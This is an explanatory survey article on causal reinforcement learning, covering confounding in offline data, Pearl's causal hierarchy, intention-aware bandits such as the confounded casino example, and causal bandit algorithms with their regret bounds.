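# Causal reinforcement learning: faster learning, transfer from offline data, and the analysis of incentives

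## Reinforcement learning and causal models

Causal reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning that combines two older fields, reinforcement learning and causal inference. Reinforcement learning studies how an agent, a program that acts, can learn by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Causal inference distinguishes what an action causes from what merely tends to accompany it. Deng, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Reinforcement Learning*, use the name as an umbrella term for reinforcement learning methods that add assumptions or prior knowledge about the causal mechanisms behind actions and their consequences. That knowledge may be only a rough outline of which variables affect which. A complete model of the environment would be better, but researchers rarely have one.

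### The reinforcement learning loop

At each step, the agent observes the state of its environment, picks an action and receives a reward, which is a numerical score for the result. The environment then moves to a new state and the process repeats. A policy is the rule that picks an action from what the agent observes. It can be deterministic ("reorder whenever the shelf is empty") or random ("reorder with probability 0.9"). The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward, usually with later rewards reduced by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1.

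The standard mathematical form of this problem is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities P(s′ | s, a) of moving to state s′ after taking action a in state s, and a reward R(s, a). "Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier history. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) gives the example of a shop in which the state is whether the stock is full, the action is whether to order more, and the reward is the day's profit.

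An agent that already has these probabilities and rewards can simply compute the best policy. It solves for Q(s, a), the expected discounted total from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards, using the Bellman equation:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) max Q(s′, a′),

where the sum runs over next states s′ and the maximum over next actions a′. Reinforcement learning proper begins when the agent does not know P and R and has to learn from data.

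A bandit is the one-step case of reinforcement learning. The agent faces the same decision repeatedly, and no state carries over from one round to the next. Each action is called an arm, after the lever of a slot machine. The running example here is a bandit from Bareinboim and colleagues' text. A clinic treats patients with a chronic disease one at a time. Each patient gets treatment 0 or treatment 1, and the reward is 1 if the patient recovers and 0 if not.

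Regret measures how much reward a learner loses against the best available policy. Suppose treatment 0 cures 40% of patients and treatment 1 cures 10%. Every patient on treatment 1 then costs 0.3 of an expected recovery. Cumulative regret adds up these losses over all T rounds:

R(T) = T × (expected reward of the best arm) − (sum of the expected rewards of the arms actually chosen).

Simple regret depends only on the final choice. An agent that tries each treatment on 50 patients and then always chooses treatment 0 has a simple regret of 0 and a cumulative regret of 50 × 0.3 = 15, however many patients follow. If it settles on treatment 1 instead, its simple regret is 0.3 and its cumulative regret grows by 0.3 with each new patient. Cumulative regret is the natural measure when outcomes during the trials matter, as they do to patients, while simple regret suits a laboratory or simulator,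 where only the final policy matters. A common minimum requirement for a learner is that R(T)/T shrinks towards zero as T grows.

The last distinction is where the data come from. In online learning the agent acts in the environment and observes what follows, while in offline learning it gets a fixed record that it can't add to. Some behaviour policy, often a person's, produced that record, and the learner may not know what information that person used to choose actions, which is the source of the problem in the clinic.

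### Structural causal models

A structural causal model is a set of functions, one per variable, that fix each variable from its direct causes and from unmodelled noise, together with a probability distribution for the noise. For the clinic, Bareinboim and colleagues use a single noise variable, the patient's age U, rescaled to run evenly from 0 to 1. With the gap between the treatments set at 0.3, the model reads:

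- Treatment: X = 1 if U < 0.8, otherwise X = 0.
- Recovery: Y = 1 if U < 0.4 − 0.3X, otherwise Y = 0.

The first function describes how the physician assigns treatments. The oldest fifth of patients get treatment 0 and everyone else gets treatment 1. The second function determines who recovers. Patients on treatment 0 recover if their age is below 0.4, while those on treatment 1 recover only if it is below 0.1. Anyone who knew both functions would give everybody treatment 0, but the learner doesn't know them. It sees only X and Y for each patient, because privacy rules hide the age.

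A causal diagram shows the structure of such a model without the numbers. It has a node for each observed variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. A two-headed arrow between two variables marks a hidden common cause. The clinic's diagram has two nodes, an arrow from X to Y, and a two-headed arrow between them for age.

In Deng and colleagues' example of a longer chain, one arrow runs from eating fruit to vitamin C intake and another from vitamin C intake to scurvy, but none runs directly from fruit to scurvy. Omitting an arrow is a stronger assumption than drawing one, because it rules out a direct effect, whereas an arrow means only that one variable may affect another. A diagram with fewer arrows therefore makes stronger assumptions, which give a learner more information if they are correct.

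Age is a confounder in the clinic, a common cause of the action and its outcome. A learner that cannot observe a confounder can misjudge the action's effect. The first step in correcting for this is to define an intervention, written do(X = x), which sets X to x from outside so that its usual causes no longer affect it. In the model, this means replacing the physician's function with X = x and leaving every other function unchanged. P(Y = 1 | X = 0) is the recovery rate among patients who got treatment 0, while P(Y = 1 | do(X = 0)) is the recovery rate if the clinic gave treatment 0 to everyone. A full policy likewise replaces the physician's function with the agent's own rule.

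### Why the record favours the worse treatment

The two kinds of rate come apart badly:

| Treatment | Share of recorded patients | Recovery rate in the record | Recovery rate when assigned to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 80% | 0.125 | 0.1 |

The recorded patients on treatment 0 all have U of at least 0.8, and nobody with U above 0.4 recovers on either treatment. Their recovery rate is therefore exactly 0, even though treatment 0 is the better one. The physician's selection by age also slightly raises the recorded recovery rate for treatment 1. That treatment cures patients with U below 0.1, a tenth of the population, but the physician never gives it to the oldest fifth, so its recorded rate is 0.1/0.8 = 0.125. A learner that relies on these rates picks treatment 1 and cures 10% of patients, when treatment 0 would have cured 40%.

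More records of the same kind would not help, because the error does not depend on sample size. Recording each patient's age would not help in this clinic either. Every age group received only one of the two treatments, so the treatments cannot be compared within a group.

Bareinboim and colleagues show that no calculation can recover the right answer from the record. They construct a second clinic where the physician's choice is unrelated to the patient's chances. Treatment 0 never works there, and treatment 1 cures a random 12.5% of those who take it. This clinic also gives treatment 1 to 80% of patients, and its recorded recovery rates are 0 and 0.125, the same as in the first clinic. It fits the same diagram too, since a two-headed arrow allows a hidden common cause without requiring one. But treatment 1 is better in the second clinic and worse in the first, so no algorithm can determine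 the better treatment from the record and the diagram alone.

In technical terms, the effect of treatment is not identifiable. A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data of the given kind, together with the causal diagram, would determine it exactly. *A Review of Causal Decision Making* (Ge, Cai and colleagues, 2026) defines this as a test that any two models that satisfy the assumptions and produce the same data must agree on the quantity. The two clinics fail this test because they produce the same data but differ in the effect of treatment. The record still confines each true rate to an interval, called a causal bound, that an online learner can use.

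The difference between observing and acting also matters in problems with many steps. In the shop example, a hidden operating error affects both the manager's orders and the profit. The manager's records show an expected profit of 0.1 on days with an empty stock and no order, but an agent that imposes "no order" on an empty stock can expect 0.82. With a discount factor of 0.9, the manager's own policy earns a total of 1, and the best policy that looks only at the stock earns 8.2. These toy numbers were chosen to make the gap wide, but the point is general. The usual definition of a Markov decision process gives one set of transition probabilities and rewards, while a confounded environment has two, one for observing and one for acting, and only the second describes what an agent's own actions will do.

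### Seeing, doing and imagining

Judea Pearl, the computer scientist whose work most of this field builds on, sorts causal questions into three levels. Seeing covers what we can infer about one thing from observing another, such as how likely a patient is to recover given that they got treatment 1. Doing covers the effects of interventions, such as how many patients would recover if the clinic gave everyone treatment 0. Imagining covers counterfactuals, or what would have happened under another action, given what did happen.

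For the clinic, a question of the third kind is how many of the patients who got treatment 1 and did not recover would have recovered on treatment 0. Under the model, these patients have ages between 0.1 and 0.8, and treatment 0 would have cured those younger than 0.4, which is 0.3 out of 0.7, or about 43%. A randomized trial would reveal the recovery rates of 0.4 and 0.1 but not this figure. No patient can take both treatments in the same circumstances, so a trial can't show whether the patients that treatment 1 cures are among those that treatment 0 would cure. Calculating the figure requires knowing or assuming the model's functions.

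According to Deng and colleagues' summary of the Causal Hierarchy Theorem, being able to answer questions at one level almost never guarantees being able to answer questions at a higher one. Data from watching generally don't determine the effects of acting, and data from acting generally don't determine counterfactuals. Answering the higher-level questions therefore requires extra assumptions, often in the form of a causal diagram. Most disagreements in the field are about whether those assumptions hold and whether the gain is worth the trouble of stating them.

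### Where the field came from, and what it promises

Reinforcement learning and causal modelling developed separately. Work on bandit problems goes back to William Thompson in 1933 and Herbert Robbins in 1952. Economists were modelling interventions in the 1940s, and Ge and colleagues trace the graphical framework for causal models to a 1995 paper by Pearl. Bareinboim, Andrew Forney and Pearl wrote an early paper combining the two fields, a 2015 conference paper on bandits with unobserved confounders.

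Five years later, the tutorial *Causal Reinforcement Learning* at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) set out a research programme. According to its abstract, causal inference and reinforcement learning had developed with "virtually no interaction", though both deal with counterfactual relations. The tutorial proposed the name "causal reinforcement learning" for studying them together. Deng and colleagues presented their 2023 survey of the field as the first comprehensive one. By 2026 there were several surveys, as well as a long introduction by Bareinboim and colleagues, from which the clinic example comes.

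Researchers who survey the field promise large benefits from causal models. Deng and colleagues list better generalisation and transfer of knowledge to new environments, protection against spurious correlations, learning from fewer samples, and gains in explainability, fairness and safety. An agent's designer can also use a causal influence diagram, which marks some nodes as the agent's decisions and some as its utility, to see which variables a training objective gives the agent reason to influence.

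In *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning*, da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues (2025) write that causal reinforcement learning "dramatically improves sample efficiency", meaning that a learner needs far fewer trials to reach a given level of performance. They cite their own experiment on four small tasks, including a bandit and a version of blackjack. In each task, a hidden variable, redrawn every episode, determines the best behaviour. Their method estimates the hidden variable from the episode so far and bases its policy on the estimate. It scored 98.7 on average, compared with 74.7 for a standard algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), and 98.6 for a version that was given the hidden variable.

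That is a large improvement in performance, but it is weak evidence for the claim it is meant to support. The main comparison is between final scores, not the number of trials each method needed to reach the same score, and on these tasks the standard algorithm levelled off at a lower score. The new method also had a memory of the episode, which the standard algorithm lacked, and the part that guesses the hidden variable was trained on its true value. Some of the gain may therefore come from memory and extra labels rather than from the causal model. Elsewhere in the survey, da Costa Cunha and colleagues are more cautious, and list guarantees on sample complexity (the number of samples a method provably needs) among the field's open problems.

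## When an agent's own experience already shows cause and effect

The clinic's record misleads a learner because the physician chose treatments by age, which the learner can't see. An agent that picks its own actions doesn't have this problem. If it had assigned the treatments itself, using only what it could observe or a coin flip, no hidden variable would have influenced its choices, and the recovery rates in its data would show how well each treatment works. Much of reinforcement learning is like this, which raises the question of what a causal model would add. Schulte and Poupart (2024) make the most careful sceptical case in *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal*, arguing that an agent learning online has no confounding to correct because the ordinary conditional probabilities in its data are already causal. On their account, causal models have the most to offer in offline learning.

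### Seeing everything that drove the action

A reward can't cause an action that came before it, so if the two are correlated, either the action affects the reward or something else affects both. A learner that observes this common cause can account for it by comparing actions among cases where the cause had the same value, so only an unobserved common cause is a problem.

Schulte and Poupart make this precise in a lemma. Let C be a set of variables that includes every direct cause of the action A. Then, for any outcome Y,

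P(Y | C = c, do(A = a)) = P(Y | C = c, A = a).

The proof starts with the joint probability of all the variables, which in a causal model is the product of each variable's probability given its direct causes. Intervening on A removes A's factor from this product and leaves the others unchanged. Once the values of A and all its direct causes are fixed, that factor is a constant. It cancels from the numerator and denominator of the conditional probability, so removing it makes no difference.

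But the constant must not be zero, so the behaviour policy has to take action a at least sometimes in situation c. This means an agent has to explore even if it knows all the reasons for its own actions. The clinic does not meet this condition either, because each age group got only one treatment.

The lemma applies whenever the behaviour policy and the policy being learned take the same observations as input, even if the policies themselves differ. Schulte and Poupart call this condition observation-equivalence. The published version, *When Should Reinforcement Learning Use Causal Reasoning?* (Schulte and Poupart, 2025), gives a slightly more general condition, which requires that the learner be able to execute the behaviour policy, so its observations must include everything that policy used. If earlier observations influenced an action, the learner must also condition on them, or on a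 summary of what the agent believed at the time. A randomised policy's actions also depend on an internal coin flip, but the learner can ignore it as long as it affects nothing except the action.

An online agent meets the condition because it runs the behaviour policy itself. It still meets the condition if it sometimes explores with random actions, retrains on stored data from its own earlier policies, or cannot observe parts of the environment. A hidden factor may affect the reward, but it can influence the agent's choice only through what the agent observed.

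Offline learning is only sometimes safe. It is safe to use a log to evaluate the same policy that produced it, because the policy's inputs haven't changed. A log from a fully observed environment is also safe. For example, the first phase of training AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, used games between Go masters, and in Go both players and the learner see the whole board. Evaluating a new policy from someone else's log is unsafe when that person saw more than the log contains. In Schulte and Poupart's example, a driver brakes on seeing the tail lights of the car ahead, but the drone recording them captures the cars' positions and not their lights.

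### The injured athlete

In a worked example from sport, a player is healthy or injured, is near the goal or far from it, and faces a healthy or an injured goalkeeper, each with probability 1/2. The player shoots only when healthy and near the goal. A shot scores only if the player is healthy and near the goal and the goalkeeper is injured.

The athlete knows their own health. For a healthy athlete near the goal, a shot scores with probability 1/2, whether we observe them choosing to shoot or make them shoot. The goalkeeper's health is hidden from the athlete, but it doesn't influence the decision to shoot, so it isn't a confounder.

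A coach watching from the stands can see where a player is but not whether the player is injured. In the coach's record, shots from near the goal score half the time because only healthy players take them. If the coach orders everyone near the goal to shoot, half the shooters will already be injured, and the scoring rate will fall to 1/4. In *When Should Reinforcement Learning Use Causal Reasoning*, the slides for a talk on this work, Schulte and Poupart tell this as a story about a real hockey coach who copies a rival team's shooting, scores on 25% of shots instead of 50%, and concludes that his players are worse.

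The error carries over into long-run values. Suppose the coach considers a policy of shooting half the time when near the goal. A player who doesn't shoot has a 50% chance of keeping possession near the goal and facing the same choice again. With the recorded scoring rate, the policy's value V satisfies V = 1/4 + V/4, so V = 1/3. With the true effect of an ordered shot, V = 1/8 + V/4, so V = 1/6, half the value estimated from the record.

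### What-if questions and hindsight questions

The questions so far have been about interventions, the middle level of Pearl's hierarchy. Schulte and Poupart divide counterfactuals, the level above, into two kinds of question. A what-if question is about an action the agent didn't choose and doesn't use the outcome of the action it did choose, such as "What if I had shot instead of passing?" A hindsight question also uses that outcome, such as "I passed and we failed to score. What if I had shot?"

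An agent's own experience is enough to answer what-if questions. If the learner observes all the causes of the action, the agent's choice to pass gives no further information about what a shot would have done, so the answer is the ordinary conditional probability of scoring given a shot. The coach does learn something from the choice, because a player near the goal who doesn't shoot must be injured and would have no chance of scoring if made to shoot. For the coach, the chance of scoring with a shot from near the goal is therefore 1/2 for players who chose to shoot, 1/4 for players in general, and 0 for players who chose not to.

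Even the athlete can't answer hindsight questions from conditional probabilities alone. Suppose a healthy player near the goal passes, and the team scores a moment later. The goalkeeper must be injured, so a shot would certainly have gone in, even though a shot had only a 1/2 chance of scoring as judged before the pass. Reaching this conclusion requires a model of how the goalkeeper's health affects scoring, which counts of past shots and goals don't provide.

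In their slides, Schulte and Poupart doubt that hindsight answers are of much direct use, because an agent doesn't yet know the outcome when it decides what to do. They do see promise in using these answers to generate extra training data, a method that a later section covers.

### How far the argument reaches

All of this concerns bias, the error that would remain with unlimited data. The lemma guarantees that a sufficiently exploratory online agent is estimating the right quantities, but it does not limit how many trials the agent needs to estimate them well. An agent that observes twenty yes-or-no variables can face about a million situations. If a causal diagram shows that only five of the variables matter for the decision, 32 situations remain. Schulte and Poupart accept this, and list the diagram's structure and the ability to answer hindsight questions as benefits that online agents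 keep.

Observation-equivalence also doesn't protect a learner that copies behaviour instead of predicting rewards. Schulte and Poupart take an example from Pim de Haan and colleagues, in which a program learns to drive by imitating a person. The program and the driver see the same things, including the car's own brake light. The light comes on when the driver brakes, so it predicts braking almost perfectly, and the program learns to brake only when the light is already on, regardless of the traffic. It treats an effect of braking as a reason for it, which can happen when the data are too coarse in time to separate the two. Schulte and Poupart suggest imitating what the driver would do if someone set the light from outside, which removes the misleading correlation.

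A more basic challenge is to the premise that an agent knows what drives its own actions. People often don't.

### A casino that exploits its customers' habits

In 2015 Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl, in *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders*, built a bandit problem around this possibility. A casino discovers that two things together predict which of two slot machines a customer will play: whether the customer is drunk and whether the machine is blinking. The customers have no idea that either one influences them. Half of them are drunk, and the lights blink half the time, independently of who is playing. The casino installs machines that detect the situation and adjust the chance of a win:

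| Customer | Lights | Machine 1 pays | Machine 2 pays | Machine the customer is inclined to play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sober | Off | 0.10 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Sober | Blinking | 0.50 | 0.10 | 2 |
| Drunk | Off | 0.40 | 0.20 | 2 |
| Drunk | Blinking | 0.20 | 0.40 | 1 |

In every row, the customer is drawn to the machine that pays less. Customers who choose their own machine win 15% of the time on either one. For machine 1, this is the average of 0.10 and 0.20. The law requires a payout rate of at least 30%, so the state sends inspectors, who assign customers to machines at random. Each machine's payout rate is now the average of its whole column, 0.30, so the casino passes the inspection.

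A standard bandit algorithm does no better than the inspectors. It compares the average payout of the two machines, finds 0.30 for both, and ends up choosing between them no better than a coin flip. Yet a customer who always plays the other machine from the one they are drawn to wins 45% of the time:

| How the customer comes to play | Machine 1 | Machine 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Following their inclination | 0.15 | 0.15 |
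| Random assignment | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Against an inclination towards the other machine | 0.45 | 0.45 |

These are the coach's three numbers in a different order. The last row is the answer to a what-if question, and it differs from the other two because nobody observes what caused the inclination.

Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl turn this into a decision rule. The usual rule picks the action a with the highest E(Y | do(X = a)). Theirs has the agent pause just before acting, note the action x it was about to take, and pick the a with the highest

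E(Y_a | X = x),

where Y_a is the reward the agent would get by taking action a. The inclination works as a clue to the hidden factors. A customer drawn to machine 1 is either sober with the lights off or drunk with the lights blinking, and in both situations machine 2 pays more.

The agent can estimate these quantities without learning about the drink or the lights. When a and x are the same, the value is the recorded rate, 0.15. With two machines, the remaining values follow from the recorded and randomised rates. Half of customers are drawn to each machine, so machine 1's randomised rate is 0.30 = 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.5 × q, where q is its payout rate for customers drawn to machine 2. This gives q = 0.45. With three or more machines, there are too many unknowns for this method, so the agent has to experiment. It notes what it was about to do, randomises what it actually does, and keeps separate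 averages for each intended action.

This is all consistent with the lemma. The randomised rate of 0.30 is the correct causal effect of assigning either machine to customers in general. Randomising removes the bias but also discards the inclination, which was the only available clue to the hidden factors. If the agent records the inclination and bases its final action on that alone, it knows everything that determined the action, and the lemma applies again.

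### How much the intention is worth

Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl tested the rule in simulation, with 1,000 plays per run and 1,000 runs. They measured regret against an ideal player who can see both hidden factors. All three learners used Thompson sampling, which keeps a range of plausible payout rates for each machine, draws one at random from each range, and plays the machine with the highest draw. The standard version, which ignores the inclination, had an average cumulative regret of 150.47, about what one would expect from losing 0.15 on each of 1,000 plays. A version that treated the inclination as an extra observation had a regret of 11.03, and the full causal version had a regret of 0.94.

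In a second casino, machine 1 has the higher recorded win rate among customers who follow their inclination (40% to 15%), but machine 2 has the higher rate under random assignment (37.5% to 35%). Going against the inclination is again the best policy and wins 45% of the time. Regret was 83.56 for the standard version, 13.39 for the version given the inclination as an extra observation, and 4.71 for the causal version.

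In both casinos, roughly nine tenths of the improvement came from recording the inclination and treating it like any other observation. The causal version also benefited from starting with the recorded payout rates, which showed the average payout from following the inclination, and from giving extra weight to whichever machine looked better. Only the use of the recorded rates requires a causal argument, and the experiment doesn't separate its effect from that of the extra weighting.

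One could object that the casino is just a contextual bandit, a bandit in which the learner sees some relevant information before each choice. In their 2026 introduction to the field, Bareinboim and colleagues reply that an intended action differs from ordinary context because it exists only while the agent is left to follow its inclination, and a standard algorithm overrides it without recording it. This is a good reason to measure the intended action, but it gives less support for learning from it differently than from other context. Their own algorithm runs a separate copy of a standard bandit method for each intended action, which is a natural way to handle any context with a few possible values.

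They also prove that the best intention-aware policy never earns less than the best policy that ignores intentions, because it could always ignore them too. The two earn the same when no hidden factor affects both action and reward. With K arms, their algorithm's cumulative regret after T rounds is at most a constant times K√(T log T), so the average loss per round shrinks towards zero. An algorithm that ignores intentions can keep losing a fixed amount per round. In the casino that amount is 0.15, and Bareinboim and colleagues show that it can reach 0.5. This could happen if customers were drawn to each machine equally often, always lost on the one they were drawn to and always won on the other.

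*Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) widens the set of possible actions in bandit problems. An action can also give part of a system the value that a variable would have taken under another intervention.

### When software would be in the gambler's position

In response to the casino example, Schulte and Poupart grant that people can be unaware of what causes their intentions. They argue that a program is different because its interface defines its possible inputs, and those inputs cause its outputs. A learning agent with access to the program that chose its actions can therefore condition on all of those inputs. This seems right for a single program that logs its own inputs, which covers most online reinforcement learning.

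The answer depends on that access. A learner that takes over from another company's controller, whose sensors it can't read, is in much the same position as the coach. Software that works alongside a person is probably more common. In the shop from the previous section, the manager's orders reflect a hidden error, and the best policy that ignores those orders earns 8.2. Bareinboim and colleagues calculate that a system that also sees what the manager is about to order can earn 9, in this case by always doing the opposite.

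They call such a system semi-autonomous because it needs the person to keep making decisions even when it overrules them. They also give a planning method for cases where the system can consult the person only a limited number of times. In the shop, the gain over full automation is modest, and it depends on whether the manager's intentions keep reflecting the hidden error in the same way. A manager who notices that the software reverses every order may start asking for the opposite of what they want, and the rule would then pick the wrong action.

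## Fewer trials in one-step problems with a known causal diagram

An agent that chooses its own actions from what it observes has no confounding to correct, but it may still need many trials to find the best action. A causal diagram can reduce that number by letting a trial of one action count as evidence about others, and by showing that some actions are never worth trying. Most of the theory concerns causal bandits, which are bandit problems where an action sets one or more variables in a causal diagram and the reward is another variable in it. This section assumes the learner has the correct diagram from the start, and a later section covers bandits whose diagram is unknown.

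### Watching first, then testing what is rare

Lattimore, Lattimore and Reid (2016), in *Causal Bandits*, illustrate the problem with a farmer whose crop depends on temperature, a soil nutrient and moisture. Each season she can afford to control at most one of them, for example by using heat lamps or irrigation. The weather determines the rest, and at harvest she records all three along with the yield. After T seasons she must choose one intervention to use from then on, so simple regret is the natural way to evaluate her choice.

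An ordinary bandit algorithm treats "heat lamps" and "irrigation" as unrelated arms. It estimates the value of heat lamps only from the seasons in which the farmer used them. But a naturally hot season is also evidence about the effect of heat, even if she irrigated or did nothing that season.

The simplest version of this problem is the parallel bandit. It has N variables, X₁ to X_N, which are each 0 or 1 and vary independently. Each has an arrow into the reward Y, and there are no other arrows and no hidden common causes. If the learner doesn't set Xᵢ, it is 1 with probability qᵢ. The reward is also 0 or 1, and the probability that it is 1 can depend on the N variables in any way. In each round the learner either does nothing or sets one variable to 0 or 1.

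Nothing in this diagram influences both Xᵢ and Y, so

P(Y = 1 | do(Xᵢ = j)) = P(Y = 1 | Xᵢ = j).

Watching is therefore as good as acting for any setting that turns up often enough by itself. Lattimore and colleagues' algorithm exploits this as follows:

1. For the first T/2 rounds, do nothing, and record every variable and the reward.
2. For each setting Xᵢ = j, count the rounds in which it occurred and average their rewards.
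3. Use the counts to decide which settings are rare.
4. Divide the other T/2 rounds equally among the rare settings, impose each one in its share of rounds, and replace its average with the new one.
5. Choose the setting with the highest average.

The definition of "rare" has to balance two risks. If the list of rare settings is long, each gets few tests. If it is short, some settings that the learner has hardly seen will go untested. For a threshold τ between 2 and N, let I_τ be the set of variables whose less common value has a probability below 1/τ. Then

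m(q) = the smallest τ for which I_τ contains at most τ variables.

The algorithm estimates m(q) from its counts and tests the settings whose observed frequency is at most 1/m. Any more common setting appears at least about T/(2m) times during the watching phase. At most about m settings are rare, so each gets about T/(2m) test rounds. Every action therefore has at least about T/(2m) relevant rounds. Since the error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of observations, the errors are on the order of √(m/T).

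Lattimore and colleagues prove that the algorithm's simple regret is at most a constant times √((m/T) log(NT/m)). They also prove that, for every strategy, there is some reward function on which the regret is at least a constant times √(m/T), so no other strategy using the same diagram could improve on the algorithm's worst-case regret by more than a logarithmic factor. Algorithms that ignore the diagram have a worst-case regret of at least a constant times √(N/T).

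Suppose there are 50 variables. Five of them take the value 1 with probability 0.01, and the other 45 with probability 0.5. The five unbalanced variables are too many for thresholds of 2, 3 and 4 but not for τ = 5, so m = 5. With 2,000 rounds, the learner watches for the first 1,000. It sees each setting of a balanced variable about 500 times but each rare setting only about 10 times. It then divides the other 1,000 rounds among the five rare settings, 200 each. An ordinary method that split 2,000 rounds evenly among the 100 settings would give each of them 20, and would need 20,000 rounds to give each 200. This tenfold saving equals N/m. The two rates give the same factor, since √(5/T) equals √(50/T′) when T′ is ten times T, though constants and logarithms will change the exact figure.

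The saving depends on how the variables are distributed without intervention. If all 50 were equally likely to be 0 or 1, m would be 2 and the ratio would be 25. If all 50 almost never took the value 1, m would be 50 and observation would be nearly useless.

Lattimore and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations comparing their algorithm with Successive Rejects, a standard method that drops the worst-looking arms as it goes. The causal algorithm's regret grew roughly with √m, while that of Successive Rejects did not change with m, and Successive Rejects did better when m was close to N. The causal algorithm does not use rewards to allocate its rounds, so it keeps testing rare settings that have already done badly. Lattimore and colleagues suggest dropping such settings during the second half of the rounds, which should help in practice but would not improve the worst-case rate.

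The saving also depends heavily on the diagram being correct. If some hidden factor affected both moisture and yield, the averages from the watching phase would be biased in the same way as the clinic's record. The learner never imposes the common settings itself, so it would not discover the mistake no matter how long it ran.

### Sharing evidence in other diagrams

When the variables influence one another, the number of times a setting occurs is a poor guide to what the learner knows about it. Lattimore and colleagues give the example of a chain in which each variable copies the one before it, and the first is always 0 unless someone changes it. The learner learns nothing about the value 1 by only watching, but a single trial that sets the first variable to 1 also shows what would happen if the learner set any of the others to 1.

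Their method for general diagrams uses the reward's direct causes, called its parents. In a model without hidden confounders, an action affects the reward only by changing the values of the parents, so once those values are known it no longer matters which action produced them. The learner draws its actions at random from a fixed mix. Let Q be the probability of each combination of parent values under that mix. The estimated reward of an action a is then

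(1/T) Σ Yₜ × P(parent values in round t | a) / Q(parent values in round t).

This is called importance weighting. If hot, wet seasons make up 30% of seasons under action a but only 10% under the mix, each hot, wet season counts three times towards the estimate for a. One round can therefore contribute to the estimates for many actions. Very large weights would make the estimates unstable, so the method ignores rounds whose weight exceeds a cap, which introduces a small bias.

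The best mix keeps the weights low for every action. For a given mix η, Lattimore and colleagues average each action's weights over the parent values that the action produces, and define m(η) as the largest of these averages. The regret is at most a constant times √((m(η)/T) log(2T|A|)), where |A| is the number of actions. Finding the η that minimises m(η) is a convex optimisation problem, which standard software can solve. The minimum is at most |A|, and in the parallel bandit it is at most 2m(q).

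However, the learner must know in advance how likely each combination of parent values is under each action, which leaves it to learn only how the parents affect the reward. Lattimore and colleagues call this requirement "somewhat limiting" and suggest that the probabilities could come from earlier experiments on the same variables that measured a different outcome. The assumption is strong, and some of the method's advantage over an ordinary bandit algorithm comes from these probabilities rather than from the diagram.

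### When rewards during learning count

The farmer might not be willing to lose several harvests to experiments. Lattimore and colleagues left open how to use a causal diagram while keeping cumulative regret low. *Regret Analysis of Bandit Problems with Causal Background Knowledge* (Lu, Meisami and colleagues, 2019) answers this question under the same assumption of known probabilities.

A standard algorithm called UCB (upper confidence bound) scores each action by its average reward so far plus a margin that is wider for actions it has tried less, then picks the action with the highest score. The causal version keeps a score for each combination of values of the reward's parents. An action's score is the average of these scores, weighted by how likely the action is to produce each combination. Suppose there are N variables with k possible values each, and n of them are parents of the reward.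 A learner that can set any of the variables or leave them alone has (k + 1)^N actions but only k^n combinations to learn about. Up to logarithmic factors, the bound on cumulative regret over T rounds falls from √((k + 1)^N T) to √(k^n T).

These are upper bounds, so a gap between them does not prove that the ordinary algorithm does worse. Lu and colleagues therefore add a lower bound for one family of problems, in which only one of N two-valued variables affects the reward. On these problems, the regret of standard UCB grows almost as fast as √(3^N T).

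In the first simulation by Lu and colleagues, the learner could set each of four variables to one of three values or leave it alone, which gave 256 possible actions. Each variable influenced one of four two-valued parents, which gave 16 possible combinations of parent values. The regret bounds therefore differ by a factor of √(256/16) = 4. Within a few hundred rounds, the causal algorithms had about a third of the regret of their standard counterparts, averaged over 20 runs. When the four variables were given more possible values, regret rose for the standard algorithms but stayed level for the causal ones.

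They also tested the method on an email campaign modelled on data from the software company Adobe. The marketer chooses the product, the purpose of the email and the send time, while whether the reader clicks depends on the subject length, the template and the send time. This gives 80 actions but only 12 combinations of parent values. The causal algorithms again had clearly lower regret. The clicks were simulated with a made-up formula that put the chance of a click between 2/9 and 2/3, so the test shows the gain only on a realistic diagram, not in a real campaign.

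### Learning the probabilities as well

*Causal Bandits with Propagating Inference* (Yabe, Hatano and colleagues, 2018) was the first paper to handle actions that can set any group of variables anywhere in the diagram without assuming that the probabilities are known. Its algorithm estimates how each variable depends on its parents and combines these estimates to predict the reward of every action, but errors accumulate between the action and the reward. When no variable has more than a fixed number of parents, the bound on the algorithm's simple regret is on the order of N/√T, apart from logarithmic factors.

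Sawarni, Madhavan and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Good Interventions in Causal Graphs via Covering*, improve this to √(N/T). They also point out that the earlier method requires solving a non-convex optimisation problem, which is slow, and that its guarantee holds only when T is at least on the order of N¹⁶, or about 10¹⁶ rounds for ten variables. Their guarantee needs T to be at least about N³.

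The algorithm starts with a set of experiments that covers the diagram, meaning that for every variable and every combination of its parents' values, at least one experiment fixes the parents at those values and leaves the variable free. The learner can build such a set at random. If no variable has more than d parents, each experiment leaves each variable free with probability 1/(d + 1) and otherwise sets it to 0 or 1 by a coin flip. With 50 two-valued variables, at most two parents each, and 200,000 rounds, fewer than a thousand of the more than 10²³ possible experiments are enough. The learner repeats each experiment equally often, estimates how every variable responds to its parents, calculates the expected reward of each action it is considering, and picks the action with the highest.

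The rate √(N/T) is no better than what an ordinary bandit algorithm achieves with 2N single-variable actions. The method gains an advantage when actions set several variables at once, because the number of actions can then grow exponentially with N, and so can the number of trials an ordinary algorithm needs. The short form of the bound also omits a factor of √(log |A|). If the learner considers every combination of settings, log |A| is proportional to N, and the bound returns to N/√T. The bound of Yabe and colleagues contains the same factor, so this bound still improves on theirs. Another omitted factor, √(d2^d), makes the method unattractive when variables have many parents.

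Sawarni and colleagues extend the method to diagrams with hidden variables. In both versions, the learner must be free to run experiments that are not among its final choices of action. This is reasonable in a simulator or an advertising test, but less so in a hospital.

### Why controlling more variables can be worse

All these methods take the list of actions as given. Bareinboim and colleagues treat deciding whether to intervene, and on which variables, as a separate learning task. This research starts with Lee and Bareinboim's *Structural Causal Bandits* (2018), where the learner may set any group of variables, or none.

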